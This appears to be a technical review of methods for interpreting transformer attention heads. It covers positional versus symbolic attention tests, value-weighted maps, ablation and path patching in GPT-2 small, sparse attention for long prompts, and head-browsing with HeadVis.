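In a RoPE model, the shift leaves every distance unchanged, so the map should be the same under both hypotheses. The test then checks only the software and numerical precision. *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) applied shifts of 16 to 1,024 positions to 21 models that use RoPE or ALiBi, a scheme that lowers logits in proportion to distance. With 32-bit numbers, only 40 of 948,000 answers changed, while answers from models with absolute position embeddings did change.

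*When Precision Meets Position* (2024) found that shifting all positions by a constant changes RoPE attention in BFloat16, a less precise 16-bit format that many people use to run models. Most of the difference comes from the first token, and it grows with the length of the text. A slight change in a first-token column after a shift may therefore be a rounding effect, which the reader can check by repeating the test in 32-bit before drawing conclusions about the mechanism.

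### Where text edits mislead

Random text is unlike anything the model trained on, so a pattern can disappear for reasons unrelated to the hypothesis. For example, a concept induction head attends to the end of a repeated word, so it may look inactive on random tokens, which don't form whole words. When a pattern disappears, a second test with real but unrelated text helps show whether the pattern depends on particular content or only on the text being normal.

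The second difficulty is that editing one token changes the vectors of all later tokens. Replacing the line break at token 12 removes a key that later tokens could match, but it also changes their queries. The column might fade because those queries no longer match line breaks, rather than because token 12 is no longer one. Controls reduce this problem but don't eliminate it.

Later layers can also recover position from content. In a numbered list, the "3." at the start of an item shows that two items came before it, and a head can use this without any position embedding. Replacing the text with random tokens would destroy the pattern, so the test would suggest that the head follows content, even though it is in effect tracking position.

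#### Swapping the inputs of a single head

One way around the second difficulty is to rearrange the vectors that enter one head and leave the text unchanged. *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers* (Urrutia, Salas and colleagues, 2025) builds a formal definition on this idea. The definition considers the logits for one query when the tokens at two earlier positions are swapped. The head acts *positionally* if the logit at each position stays the same after the swap, and *symbolically*, meaning that it follows content, if the logits move with the tokens.

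A head can be both positional and symbolic only if its attention is uniform. Suppose tokens *a* and *b* swap places. If the head is positional, *b* now gets the logit that *a* had, and if it is symbolic, *b* keeps its own logit. If both are true, *a* and *b* must have had equal logits before the swap. The same argument applies to every other pair, so all the logits are equal.

Real heads rarely follow only content or only position. To measure how much they follow each, Urrutia and colleagues swap whole blocks of tokens and use cosine similarity to compare the average attention on the two blocks before and after the swap. Suppose the averages are 0.06 and 0.01 before the swap. A perfectly symbolic head, which follows only content, gives 0.01 and 0.06 afterwards. This result has a similarity of 1 to the swapped values and 0.32 to the original ones, so a head with no positional behaviour can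 still score 0.32 for it. If the averages are 0.030 and 0.025, both scores are at least 0.98 whether the head follows content or position, so two high scores together mean that attention is nearly even between the blocks.

They applied the scores to Gemma 2 2B, using a prompt of 256 statements such as "Alice likes the color Red" and a question about one person. Heads in early layers behaved mostly positionally and those in late layers mostly symbolically. The scores also depended on which statement the question was about. Symbolic behaviour dominated for the first statement, but positional behaviour gradually came to dominate for later ones. The same head can therefore be classified differently depending on how far back the relevant text is.

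The method cannot identify positional heads in GPT-2, where the position vectors are part of what enters the head and no later step adds position. Swapping two tokens' inputs moves their position information with them, so by this definition every GPT-2 head acts symbolically, including head 11 of layer 4, the cleanest previous-token head in the model. A text edit would correctly show that this head's diagonal stays one place back. Swapping inputs is therefore more informative in RoPE models, where the rotation happens inside the head, though even there an input vector may contain positional information from earlier layers.

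### Heads that use both content and distance

Suppose the stripe follows the moved phrase from offset 39 to offset 46, but its weight drops from 0.55 to 0.40, while in the control it stays at 0.55. The head then matches the phrase but also attends more strongly to nearer matches. The blog post *'Recency bias' in an induction head* reports this kind of effect in a two-layer model without MLPs. Each test sequence contains a token A three times, first followed by B, then followed by C, and finally at the end of the sequence. The model gave B and C about equal probability when the second A was far from the end, but when it was within about four tokens of the end, C became clearly more likely and the induction head attended more strongly to it.

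The induction head still attended more to recent tokens in random text with the position embeddings removed and all but one of the eight first-layer heads switched off. The post tentatively attributes this to averaging. A head that spreads its attention over all earlier tokens outputs the average of their values, and the average of *m* unrelated vectors of length 1 has a length of about 1/√*m*. That is 0.71 at the second token and 0.14 at the fiftieth, so the output's length roughly indicates the token's position. Removing position embeddings is therefore not enough to show that a pattern is independent of position.

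Content can outweigh distance. In *Induction head circuits for longer sequences*, the same model processes sequences of the form A X B … C X D … A X. D follows the more recent X, but B follows the X that, like the final one, comes after A. The model gave B a probability of 0.065 and D 0.013. B's lead shrank when more shared tokens separated A and C from the end of the match, and in the longest sequences D was slightly ahead, at 0.049 to 0.047.

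To separate the effect of content from that of position, Oskin divides a head's attention to a match by its average attention at the same distance. For heads that attend to an earlier copy of the current token, the pooled ratio was 1.72 when only that token matched, 3.80 when two tokens in a row matched, and 6.08 for three. The ratio cancels out any general preference for nearby tokens, so the increase shows that longer matches attract more attention.

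Some tasks need both content and position. To find the most recent earlier occurrence of a word, a head must match the word and tell which match is nearer. Urrutia and colleagues prove that a simple one-layer model can't do this if its head acts purely positionally or purely symbolically, but a head with two RoPE pairs can. One pair doesn't rotate and scores how well the words match, while the other rotates slowly and favours nearer tokens. If both matches get a logit of 4 from the first pair, and the second pair adds 1.0 for the nearer match and 0.5 for the further one, the nearer match gets 1.65 times as much attention as the further one.

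Distance may also matter less the further back a match is. Oskin found that in Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, only the slowly rotating pairs still matter beyond a few thousand tokens. The model could still find a distant key that was given a different position within the range it trained on. A test with copies 40 tokens apart therefore doesn't establish how the same head behaves when they are 10,000 apart.

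A conclusion about whether attention follows content or position should apply to one pattern on one kind of text, not to the whole head. Oskin sorted the attention of all 1,024 heads in Mistral-7B into twelve operations, such as attending to the previous token or to an earlier copy. Excluding attention sinks, the median head's main operation accounted for only 23% of its attention, and just one head came close to performing a single operation. The exact figures depend on how Oskin defined the categories, but a head with a clear diagonal can evidently do other things as well.

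### Splitting a logit into position and content

Another approach is to calculate how much position and content each contribute to a logit. Song and Zhong (2023), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, do this by averaging. They run thousands of texts through a model and write the vector at position *t* of text *c* as

$$h_{c,t} = \mu + \mathrm{pos}_t + \mathrm{cvec}_{c,t}$$

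Here μ is the average over all texts and positions, pos<sub>t</sub> is the difference between the average at position *t* and μ, and cvec<sub>c,t</sub> is the rest, which varies with the text. If we leave μ aside, a logit is the sum of four terms, each of which can be plotted as a separate map: position with position, position with content, content with position, and content with content.

In GPT-2, the position-position term accounted for most of the attention to neighbouring tokens. The content-content term accounted for most of the attention in heads that attend to identical tokens or to the token after an earlier copy. This supports the conclusion from moving the phrase, and it requires no edits to the text. The split is only as reliable as the averages, though. If every text has a line break at token 12, pos<sub>12</sub> will include the line break's effect. The method also suits GPT-2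 better than RoPE models. The positional part had a relative size of 0.84 in GPT-2 but only 0.14 in Llama 2 on the same kind of text, as expected, since Llama 2 doesn't add position to the residual stream.

Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, splits the attention weights in GPT-2 small's first layer into two factors:

$$A(i,j) \approx \frac{p_{ij}\, c_{ij}}{\sum_{k \le i} p_{ik}\, c_{ik}}$$

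The factor *p* is the attention the head would give each position if all the tokens were identical, and *c* is the adjustment for the actual tokens. Suppose three tokens have *p* of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and *c* of 1, 4 and 1. The products are 0.5, 1.2 and 0.2, and dividing each by their sum, 1.9, gives attention shares of 0.26, 0.63 and 0.11. The second token has the brightest entry because of its content, but the first gets more than the third because of its position. For the six heads Gibson studied, the approximation typically put about 5% of the attention in the wrong place. All six spread their attention broadly, so the 5% figure may not apply to heads with sharp lines.

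For RoPE models, Bento (2026), in *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone*, separates what the logit would be without rotation from the change that rotation makes:

$$\ell_{ij} \propto x_i^{\top} W_Q^{\top} W_K\, x_j \;+\; x_i^{\top} W_Q^{\top}\,[R(i-j) - I]\, W_K\, x_j$$

The matrix *R* is the rotation for the distance between the tokens, and *I* is the identity, which leaves a vector unchanged. Bento compares the sizes of the two matrices between *x<sub>i</sub>* and *x<sub>j</sub>*, averaged over distances of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. This requires only the model's weights. In four models, heads with high induction scores tended to have a small second part, with rank correlations between −0.55 and −0.74. The ten strongest induction heads were all in the lowest 7% of heads on this measure in TinyLlama-1.1B, but only in the lowest 30% in Mistral-7B.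 The measure shows how much a head *could* depend on distance, so a head with a large second part may still be unaffected by position on a given text.

The second term is not purely positional, because it also contains both token vectors. *Deconstructing Positional Information* (2025) explains that RoPE multiplies content and position, whereas older schemes add them. If a token's key vector doubles in length, for example, the effect of distance doubles too. How much of a RoPE head's behaviour counts as position and how much as content therefore depends partly on the chosen definition, so it is best to confirm any such split with an edit that moves the tokens.

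### Positional heads with a function

A head that follows position can still be useful, since induction heads rely on previous-token heads. In Oskin's count, half of the attention outside sinks went to the current token or the 64 before it. When he tried to predict the next token directly from what such heads attended to, they added almost nothing to a simple word-based prediction. He concludes that they gather information at the current token for later use.

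In *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads*, Urrutia, Sanchez Macias and colleagues (2026) trained small models on a task that requires positional heads. Each number in a sequence is the number of places to jump back, and the model must follow up to four jumps to reach a letter. Accuracy reached its maximum only when both positional and symbolic heads had emerged, and the model learned one-jump problems first, then two, three and four. A similar task, with matching letters in place of numbers, needed only symbolic heads. The trained models could handle much longer sequences on the letter task than on the number task, so positional mechanisms may be more fragile than symbolic ones on texts longer than those in training.

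The heads in the number task complicate the first row of the test table. At a "2" they attend two places back, and at a "4" four places back, regardless of which tokens are there. These heads are positional by the formal definition, but their maps have no fixed-offset diagonal, and the bright entries move when the numbers change. Replacing the text with random tokens would therefore make them look content-driven. A better test is to keep the number and change only the token it points to. If the attention stays in place, the head is selecting the earlier token by its position alone, at a distance set by the current token's content.

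## Finding out whether the attended token affects the output

Text edits can show why a head attends to a token, but the token may still have little effect on the output. The map shows only the attention weight, which the head multiplies by the token's transformed value vector. Suppose a head gives a line break 0.8 of its attention and a word 0.2:

| | Line break | Word |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.8 | 0.2 |
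| Length of the transformed vector | 0.1 | 2.0 |
| Length of the contribution | 0.08 | 0.40 |

The line break is four times as bright on the map, yet the word contributes five times as much.

### Weighting the map by vector length

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed plotting the length of the contribution instead of the weight:

$$\lVert A(i,j)\, f(x_j) \rVert, \qquad f(x_j) = W_O\,(W_V x_j + b_V)$$

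Here *b<sub>V</sub>* is a constant that BERT adds to every value. They computed these lengths for BERT on the Wikipedia passages that Clark and colleagues had used. In an average head, the length of *f* typically varied by about 22% around its mean, so the two maps don't differ much for most tokens. The exception is [SEP], for which the rank correlation between attention weight and vector length was −0.69, so its vectors tend to be shortest where the attention is strongest. The correlation was −0.34 for [CLS], −0.25 for full stops and commas, and close to zero for other tokens. After the weighting, these special tokens and punctuation marks generally contributed little.

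This explains why Clark and colleagues could change the attention to [SEP] slightly without much effect on BERT's predictions, and it supports their view that the column marks idle heads. Common words also have short vectors in BERT (the rank correlation between a word's rarity and its vector length was 0.75), while attention weights hardly varied with word frequency.

In a German-to-English translation model, the weighted maps also matched source words to translated words more accurately than the plain ones. Weighting doesn't require deciding beforehand which tokens are unimportant, whereas deleting the columns of special tokens and rescaling the rest does.

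However, the weighted map shows the length of each contribution but not its direction, so two long contributions that point in opposite directions both look bright even though they cancel out. The map also counts anything the tokens have in common as part of each token's contribution. For example, *b<sub>V</sub>* adds the same vector to the head's output wherever the head attends, because the weights in a row sum to 1, but the map includes it in the contribution of each attended token.

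### Removing what the values cancel

Sun and Marasović (2021), in *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability*, tested a correction that Brunner and colleagues had introduced a year earlier. It splits the map into two parts:

$$A = A^{\parallel} + A^{\perp}, \qquad A^{\parallel} V = 0$$

The rows of *V* are the value vectors. The first part doesn't affect the head's output because multiplying it by *V* gives zero. The remaining part, *A*<sup>⊥</sup>, is the *effective attention*.

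For example, three tokens might have the values (1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and attention weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The weighted sum is (0.8, 0.2). Since the first two tokens have the same value, dividing their combined weight of 0.8 differently between them gives the same sum. Effective attention divides it equally, so the weights become 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2.

In BERT, each head's value vectors have 64 entries, so in a text of more than 64 tokens there is always something to remove. In a shorter text there may be nothing to remove, in which case effective attention equals ordinary attention. A decoder model needs a separate calculation for each row, using only the values of tokens up to that row's position, because otherwise the correction can assign attention to later tokens. If the value vectors have 128 entries, the correction usually leaves the first 128 rows unchanged.

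Sun and Marasović trained BERT on five language tasks and sorted its attention maps with the classifier that Kovaleva and colleagues built. The table shows the percentage of maps in each class for a task where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another.

| | Vertical | Vertical and diagonal | Diagonal | Block | Heterogeneous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attention | 27.9 | 15.2 | 7.4 | 4.5 | 45.1 |
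| Effective attention | 11.5 | 2.8 | 12.8 | 32.6 | 40.3 |

Vertical maps were rarer with effective attention on all five tasks, though on one task they fell only from 17.6% to 14.6%. The exact percentages are uncertain because the classifier was trained on ordinary attention maps, and effective attention can be negative or larger than 1.

[SEP] and punctuation lost most of their prominence under this correction, but [CLS] remained prominent. Kobayashi and colleagues had found that [CLS] also contributed little. The results may differ because they studied BERT before fine-tuning, whereas Sun and Marasović studied it after fine-tuning on tasks that use the [CLS] vector to produce the answer.

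### Which tokens the head promotes

Neither correction shows whether a contribution makes a particular next token more or less likely. To find out, one can multiply the contribution by the vector *u<sub>t</sub>* that the model uses to score the candidate token *t*:

$$A(i,j)\; u_t^{\top} W_O W_V x_j$$

This is an OV attribution. In the opening example, suppose *u<sub>t</sub>* has length 1. The word then raises the candidate's score by 0.4 if its contribution points the same way as *u<sub>t</sub>*, lowers it by 0.4 if it points the opposite way, and leaves it unchanged if the two are at right angles. The line break can change the score by at most 0.08. A separator column that fades when weighted by vector length will therefore also fade here, whichever candidate we choose.

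An OV attribution measures only the head's direct effect on the output. It leaves out what later heads and MLPs do with the head's contribution, and this simple version also omits the model's final rescaling.

Wang and colleagues used this approach on the GPT-2 small heads that copy "Mary" in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The more these heads attended to a name, the more they promoted it, with a correlation above 0.81. To check that the heads copy names in general, the researchers sent the vectors of 1,000 name tokens through each head's OV circuit. The original name was among the five most promoted tokens over 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

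### What the attended vector contains

A column labelled "John" shows attention to the vector at that position, which may also contain information from earlier tokens. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues measured how much this matters for the two induction heads in their two-layer model. Value vectors that depended only on the attended token explained 86% of the heads' effect on the prediction error, so the column labels are a fairly good guide to what these heads copy. But these heads have only one layer of heads below them, and deeper models have more layers in which information from different tokens can mix.

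At the last token of the prompt, one group of later heads in GPT-2 small's "Mary and John" circuit gives about half of its attention to the second "John". There, these heads mainly pick up the position of the *first* "John", which earlier duplicate-token and induction heads have copied to the second. Wang and colleagues replaced the earlier heads' output with their output on sentences with different position information. This reduced the model's preference for "Mary" by at least 88% as much as intervening on the later heads directly. Using sentences with another name in the same position had less than 8% of that effect. An attention map of the later heads has a bright entry at the second "John" but doesn't show that the information concerns the first.

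### The dispute over attention as explanation

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, suspected mixing of this kind in an older type of model. Their main model was a BiLSTM, which processes a text word by word in both directions and produces a vector for each word. A single attention layer averages these vectors using the attention weights, and a final layer turns the average into an answer. Jain and Wallace argued that if the weights explain the answer, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing them should change the answer.

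The first test compared the attention weights with how much the answer changed when a word was deleted or, in the gradient measure, altered slightly. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation, the average agreement with the gradient measure was between 0.08 and 0.47, depending on the dataset. In a simpler model that doesn't mix information between words before the attention layer, it was between 0.48 and 0.84. This is good evidence that mixing causes much of the disagreement.

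They then kept the trained model fixed and replaced its attention weights. Shuffling the weights often changed the answer very little, even when one word had received most of the attention. They also searched for weights that were as different as possible from the originals but gave almost the same answer. In one negative film review, the model attended strongly to "waste". When they moved the attention to other words, mainly "was", the model still gave the review a score of 0.01, which is clearly negative. The main exception was recognising diabetes in hospital records, where changing the weights did affect the model's answers for positive cases, probably because a few words are decisive.

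Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the comparison with other measures but objected to the replaced weights. A model learns its attention weights together with its other parts, so weights constructed separately for each text may be ones that no trained model would produce. They also pointed out that a yes-or-no answer is a single number, which many different weightings of a 179-word review can produce. Attention can therefore provide an explanation even if others are possible.

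They first trained models with attention weights fixed to be uniform. On one set of news articles, this lowered the F1 score only from 0.964 to 0.960, so attention hardly matters for that task and results on it can't settle the dispute. On the diabetes task, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706. They also trained eight models from different random starting points. The attention weights for patients without diabetes varied considerably between these models, so it is less surprising that Jain and Wallace found very different weights for these patients.

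In a further test, they passed the attention weights to a simpler model that processes each word separately. If the weights reflect which words matter, they should help this model too. For comparison, they did the same with attention weights from another model, trained to give the same answers as the original but with different attention. The table shows the F1 scores.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
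|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Original model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Alternative model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights beat uniform ones on all four tasks, so they aren't arbitrary. The alternative weights were clearly worse on three tasks but just as good on anaemia. However, this test doesn't establish what caused the original model's answer, because a word can be useful for answering a question without being the reason the model answered as it did.

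According to *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024), both sides relied mainly on experiments, and later work found that the usefulness of attention as an explanation depends heavily on the task.

The main arguments on both sides also apply to decoder language models, but the numbers don't, because hundreds of heads in many layers contribute to each prediction. Mixing is at least as serious a problem with dozens of layers below a head, so a bright entry still isn't evidence that a word caused the output. But overwriting the attention in a decoder can also put the model into a state it never reaches by itself. A modern counterpart to the experiment with uniform weights is to check whether the model needs a head at all before interpreting its map.

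### Removing heads and blocking entries

The usual way to check this is ablation. The simplest method is to set a head's output to zero, but later parts of the model may rely on the head's average output, and Wang and colleagues found the results noisy. They instead replaced the output with its average over sentences that had the same structure but three unrelated names. The choice of average determines what the ablation tests. Theirs preserves the information that a name belongs in a certain place but removes the information about which name it is.

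To test a single entry instead of a whole head, we can block it the way the causal mask blocks later tokens. Its attention is then redistributed across the rest of the row. If we block the line break in the opening example, the word's weight rises from 0.2 to 1.0 and its contribution from 0.4 to 2.0. So a token that contributes almost nothing can still affect the output by drawing attention away from other tokens.

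Crosbie and Shutova used both methods on induction heads. They gave Llama-3-8B ten labelled sequences, with patterned ones such as "X H X H" labelled "Foo" and random ones labelled "Bar", and asked it to label a new one. They removed the 1% of heads with the highest prefix-matching scores, about ten heads, by replacing their outputs with averages over ordinary English text. As a control, they removed the same number of random heads from the same layers.

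In a separate run, they left the heads in place and blocked only their induction entries. For example, the last colon in the prompt could no longer attend to the labels that followed earlier colons. The table shows accuracy in percent, and guessing would give about 50.

| Task | Full model | Induction heads removed | Induction entries blocked | Random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition (X H X H) | 91.3 | 59.7 | 65.3 | 85.9 |
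| Recursion (V D D D) | 91.5 | 67.9 | 68.7 | 86.5 |
| Centre-embedding (X B V B X) | 80.4 | 53.0 | 56.5 | 74.6 |
| Pairs of word categories | 99.4 | 96.2 | 97.3 | 99.3 |

On the three letter tasks, blocking the entries hurt performance nearly as much as removing the heads. This is much stronger evidence that the attended tokens matter than a bright stripe is. On the word task, where the model labels pairs like "grape shark" and "couch soldier", removing heads barely affected accuracy until the share removed reached 3%, which lowered accuracy to 69.4%. Removing a random 3% left it at 98.3%.

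(Anyone who reimplements the blocking should know that the paper's formula has its row and column indices swapped. As printed, it blocks an entry that the causal mask already excludes.)

In InternLM2-20B, blocking the entries often hurt performance more than removing the heads. Removing 3% of heads reduced accuracy on the repetition task from 88.1% to 72.5%, while blocking their entries reduced it to 61.2%. Crosbie and Shutova conclude that these heads depend on their usual attention pattern. Another possible reason is that a blocked head still attends to other tokens, and information from the wrong tokens may do more harm than the average output that replaces a removed head.

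Removing induction heads also affected ordinary language tasks. In a task that involved telling subjective from objective sentences, removing 1% of heads reduced the benefit of having ten examples by 63.8% when they were induction heads and by 11.8% when they were chosen at random. On a hate-speech task, removing induction heads had no more effect than removing random ones. Crosbie and Shutova blocked individual entries only on the artificial tasks, and they note that their experiments can't show whether other mechanisms also help the model learn from examples.

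### Heads that lower the probability of the attended name

Removing a head changes the input of every later component, so it doesn't show which route the effect took. *Path patching* changes only a chosen route. To measure a head's direct effect on the answer, Wang and colleagues ran GPT-2 small on the "Mary and John" sentence and on a version with three other names. They then reran the original sentence, replacing the head's output with its output from the other version, but only along the routes that lead to the final prediction without passing through another head.

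Without patching, the logit of the correct name is on average 3.56 higher than that of the wrong one, which makes the correct name about 35 times as probable. Patching any of the three name-copying heads (heads 6 and 9 of layer 9 and head 0 of layer 10) shrank this gap. On average, 0.59 of these heads' attention goes to the correct name. But patching head 7 of layer 10 or head 10 of layer 11 widened the gap. These two heads also attend to the names, but they lower the probability of the name they attend to. When the researchers reversed the sign of what these heads' OV circuits write, the attended name was among the top five tokens 98% of the time, compared with 12% for an average head.

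A negative head's map can therefore have the same bright entry at "Mary" as the map of a head that promotes "Mary". Wang and colleagues speculate that negative heads make the model less confident and so reduce its loss when it is wrong.

Ablation can also make an important head look unimportant. When Wang and colleagues removed all three name-copying heads at once, the gap shrank by only 5%, because other heads took over. They identified eight of these backup heads, four of which already behaved much like the name-copying heads before the removal. They suggest that GPT-2 learned to compensate because its training randomly switched off parts of the network, but they didn't test this. A small drop after ablation shows that the model can manage without a head, but the head may still contribute a lot when it is present.

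The circuit also led to a prediction that can be tested without intervening inside the model. If GPT-2 small avoids "John" because that name occurs twice, repeating "Mary" as well should make it answer wrongly more often. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the last one raised the share of wrong answers from 0.7% to 23.4%. When the added sentence repeated "John" instead, the share was 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone did not cause the increase. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have found such examples without knowing the circuit.

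### Keeping only columns and diagonals

Methods for speeding up long prompts provide another kind of causal evidence, because they skip most of the attention map and must still produce good answers. In *MInference 1.0*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2024) sorted the heads of long-context models by pattern. Some attend to the first tokens and a window of recent ones, others have columns and diagonals whose positions depend on the text, and the rest attend in scattered blocks. For heads with columns and diagonals, the program computes full attention for only the last 64 tokens, uses it to estimate which columns and diagonals are strongest, and skips everything else. The method made Llama-3-8B up to ten times faster on a prompt of a million tokens, and Jiang and colleagues report that accuracy was maintained.

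In a text of 128,000 tokens, the strongest 4,096 columns (about 3%) held 96.8% of the attention. The same column positions held 83.7% in another prompt of that length, so some of the important columns depend on the text. Attention sinks account for much of the weight but contribute little to the output, so the 83.7% figure doesn't show that most of the useful information is always in the same places. When Jiang and colleagues choose a pattern for each head, they avoid this problem by comparing the head's output, which includes the values, instead of its attention weights.

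*VSPrefill* (Chen, 2026) keeps only columns and diagonals in every head. It trains a small separate network to predict which ones to keep for each text, and leaves the language model unchanged. The table compares this method with full attention and with a fixed pattern that keeps the first 128 tokens and the 2,048 most recent ones. The scores are from RULER, a set of tests that includes finding information in long texts.

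| Attention kept | Qwen3-4B, 4k tokens | Qwen3-4B, 128k tokens | Llama-3.1-8B, 4k tokens | Llama-3.1-8B, 128k tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 78.0 | 77.4 | 96.5 | 74.3 |
| Columns and diagonals chosen for each text | 77.5 | 75.2 | 96.7 | 72.8 |
| First and recent tokens | 70.9 | 36.2 | 82.0 | 6.6 |

The large losses in the last row show that these models need attention to tokens in the middle of a long text, while the small losses in the row above show that they can do without most other attention entries on these tests. Chen's headline figure is that the method keeps 98.35% of full accuracy. The paper sometimes gives this as the result at 128,000 tokens, but it matches Qwen3-4B's average on LongBench, another set of long-text tasks. On RULER at 128,000 tokens, the method keeps about 97%. Qwen3-4B lost more on LongBench questions that require combining facts from several documents,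 where its score fell from 57.6 to 52.6.

Every entry in an attention map lies on one column and one diagonal, so methods that keep only selected columns and diagonals can also preserve scattered points. If the model needs to retrieve a name from token 300 when processing token 900, keeping column 300 is enough, even if no other token attends there. Good accuracy with these methods therefore doesn't show that attention consists mostly of columns and diagonals, or that the kept lines were visible as lines in the original map.

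It also doesn't show that each kept line matters, since a method can keep many unnecessary entries without losing accuracy. A first-token column may have to stay only because removing it would shift its attention to other tokens, as with the line break in the opening example. Testing a column still requires blocking it. Both methods simplify attention only while the model processes the prompt, so their results provide little evidence about which entries matter while it writes the answer.

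## Checking a reading across many texts and heads

Removing a head on one task, as Crosbie and Shutova did, shows what the head does on that task, but it may do something unrelated on other texts. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, found that head 2 of layer 10 in GPT-2 small does two unrelated things. When a text contains "Image 2/8" and later "Image 5/", the head helps the model copy the 8. After "pic.twitter.com/", it helps predict the jumble of characters that continues the link. They wrote a set of texts for each task and removed the heads of layer 10 one at a time. On both sets, removing head 2 changed the prediction error more than removing any other head in the layer. Someone who had tested only one set would have had good causal evidence for a label that left out the head's other known task.

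To estimate how common such heads are, Kissane and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on the attention output of each layer of GPT-2 small. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that splits a vector into features, which are directions that are each active on few tokens. For each of the model's 144 heads, they examined the ten features to which the head contributes most. All ten were closely related in only 14 heads, which suggests that about 90% of the heads do at least two different things. The estimate is rough because a person has to judge which features are related, and ten features may be too few to reveal a common theme or a further behaviour.

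### When a label fits the test texts too well

Heads that share a correct label can still behave differently. GPT-2 small has two induction heads in layer 5, and Kissane and colleagues compared their prefix-matching scores on texts with short and long matches. On random text where only one token matched, head 1 scored below 0.3 and head 5 about 0.7. With two or more matching tokens, head 1 rose above 0.7. They then took real examples with longer matches and shortened each match to one token by replacing a token. Head 1 fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5 still scored 0.43. The standard test texts can't distinguish these heads, because almost every match in them is long.

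Test texts can also lead researchers to name the wrong property. In the "Mary and John" sentences, Wang and colleagues had concluded that earlier heads pass on the position of the first "John". Kissane and colleagues found that the signal mostly depends on whether that name came before or after "and". They took the two layers that contain induction heads and replaced their output at the second "John" with output from other sentences. Those sentences had different names and extra text at the start and between the two mentions, but the repeated name was on the same side of "and". The model kept 93% of its preference for the right name, on a scale where zeroing the output counts as 0%. When they changed only "and" to "alongside", it kept 43%. In the original sentences, a name's position and its side of "and" change together, so those sentences alone couldn't have revealed the difference.

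### Browsing a head with HeadVis

Anthropic's HeadVis, released in May 2026, is meant to catch such mistakes. The user starts with a scatter plot of all the heads in a model and picks a head with an extreme score, such as a high induction score. The tool then shows the head's attention on many texts, colouring each token by its largest attention weight. Hovering over a token shows where it attends. According to the documentation Luger and colleagues published with the code, the tool sorts the texts into ten groups by how strongly the head attends, so the user can look at weak cases as well as the strongest ones. It ignores the first row and column when finding the largest weight, because a first-token sink would otherwise receive the largest weight nearly everywhere.

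Once a pair of tokens looks interesting, HeadVis can run the feature analysis that traced the rhyme head's match to sounds. If each token's vector is roughly a sum of feature directions *r<sub>a</sub>* with strengths *f<sub>a</sub>*, then, leaving position aside,

$$\ell_{ij} \approx \sum_{a,b} f_a(i)\, f_b(j)\; \frac{r_a^{\top} W_Q^{\top} W_K\, r_b}{\sqrt{d}}$$

Each term in the sum pairs one feature of the attending token with one feature of the attended token. If the features' strengths are 2 and 1.5 and the fraction is 0.8, the pair adds 2 × 1.5 × 0.8 = 2.4 to the logit. A similar sum for the OV circuit shows what the head copies.

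The public code contains the browsing interface, but users have to supply the part that runs their own prompts, and the feature analysis needs an already trained set of features. It is easier to use the ready-made pages on Neuronpedia, a website for inspecting language models. Lin and Chanin (2026), in *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*, announced pages for over 36,000 heads in 37 models. They computed all of them on one collection of texts, so the pages won't show behaviour that needs another kind of text.

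#### Three behaviours in the line-width head

The head that helps Claude 3.5 Haiku measure line width attends from one line break to the previous one. In HeadVis, Luger and colleagues saw that it also attends between the pieces of years and words that the tokenizer splits, such as from "776" to "1" in "1776" and from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability". On a map, these years and words would appear as isolated points one place back, which could be mistaken for fragments of a previous-token diagonal.

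The head might have separate behaviours for years, split words and line breaks, or it might be matching one property that all these tokens share. To check this, Luger and colleagues collected the head's queries, keys and outputs for token pairs where its output was large, and plotted them along the few directions in which they vary most (principal component analysis, or PCA). Years, split words and line breaks formed separate clusters in all three plots. They treat this as a hint rather than proof, because the directions with the most variation may not be the ones that affect the logit.

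The rule for years was still wrong at the end of its range. The feature analysis of individual years suggested that the head covers 1000 to 1999, all of which the tokenizer splits the same way. But when Luger and colleagues tried different years in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986. The rule fails for just 13 of the 1,000 years, but these are recent years that many texts mention. The cause is unknown, and the cutoff might differ in other sentences because the test used a single prompt.

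#### A head whose label was too narrow

Anthropic's earlier work described another head in the same model as choosing the answer to multiple-choice questions. None of the examples where this head attended most strongly was a multiple-choice question. It was active in a sentiment classification example and in a dialogue between two speakers. PCA showed one continuous cloud with no clusters.

The features involved differed from case to case. The query feature for multiple-choice questions never occurred together with the key feature for sentiment. But the answer head's key weights mapped features for different kinds of relevant content close together, although these features were almost perpendicular in the residual stream. In the line-width head, by contrast, the features closest to a years feature were all about years. Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the answer head has one general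 function, finding content the model has marked as relevant and copying it. They aren't fully convinced, because they examined only a handful of examples. Their description is also too loose to test, since it is hard to think of a text that would clearly contradict it.

#### Attending to the odd one out

A third head attends mostly between places, people and teams. In one text it attended from "Knicks" to "Kidd" but not from "Nets" to "Kidd", although the basketball player Jason Kidd is best known as a Net. Luger and colleagues guessed that the head does not attend between things that belong together, and wrote sentences to test this. The head attended from "Madrid" to Messi but not to Modrić, who played for Real Madrid. They then generated 185 sentences that each list five cities as being in one country, when one of the five is in another. In 98% of these, the head attended from the country's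 name more to the foreign city than to any of the other four. This would happen about 20% of the time by chance.

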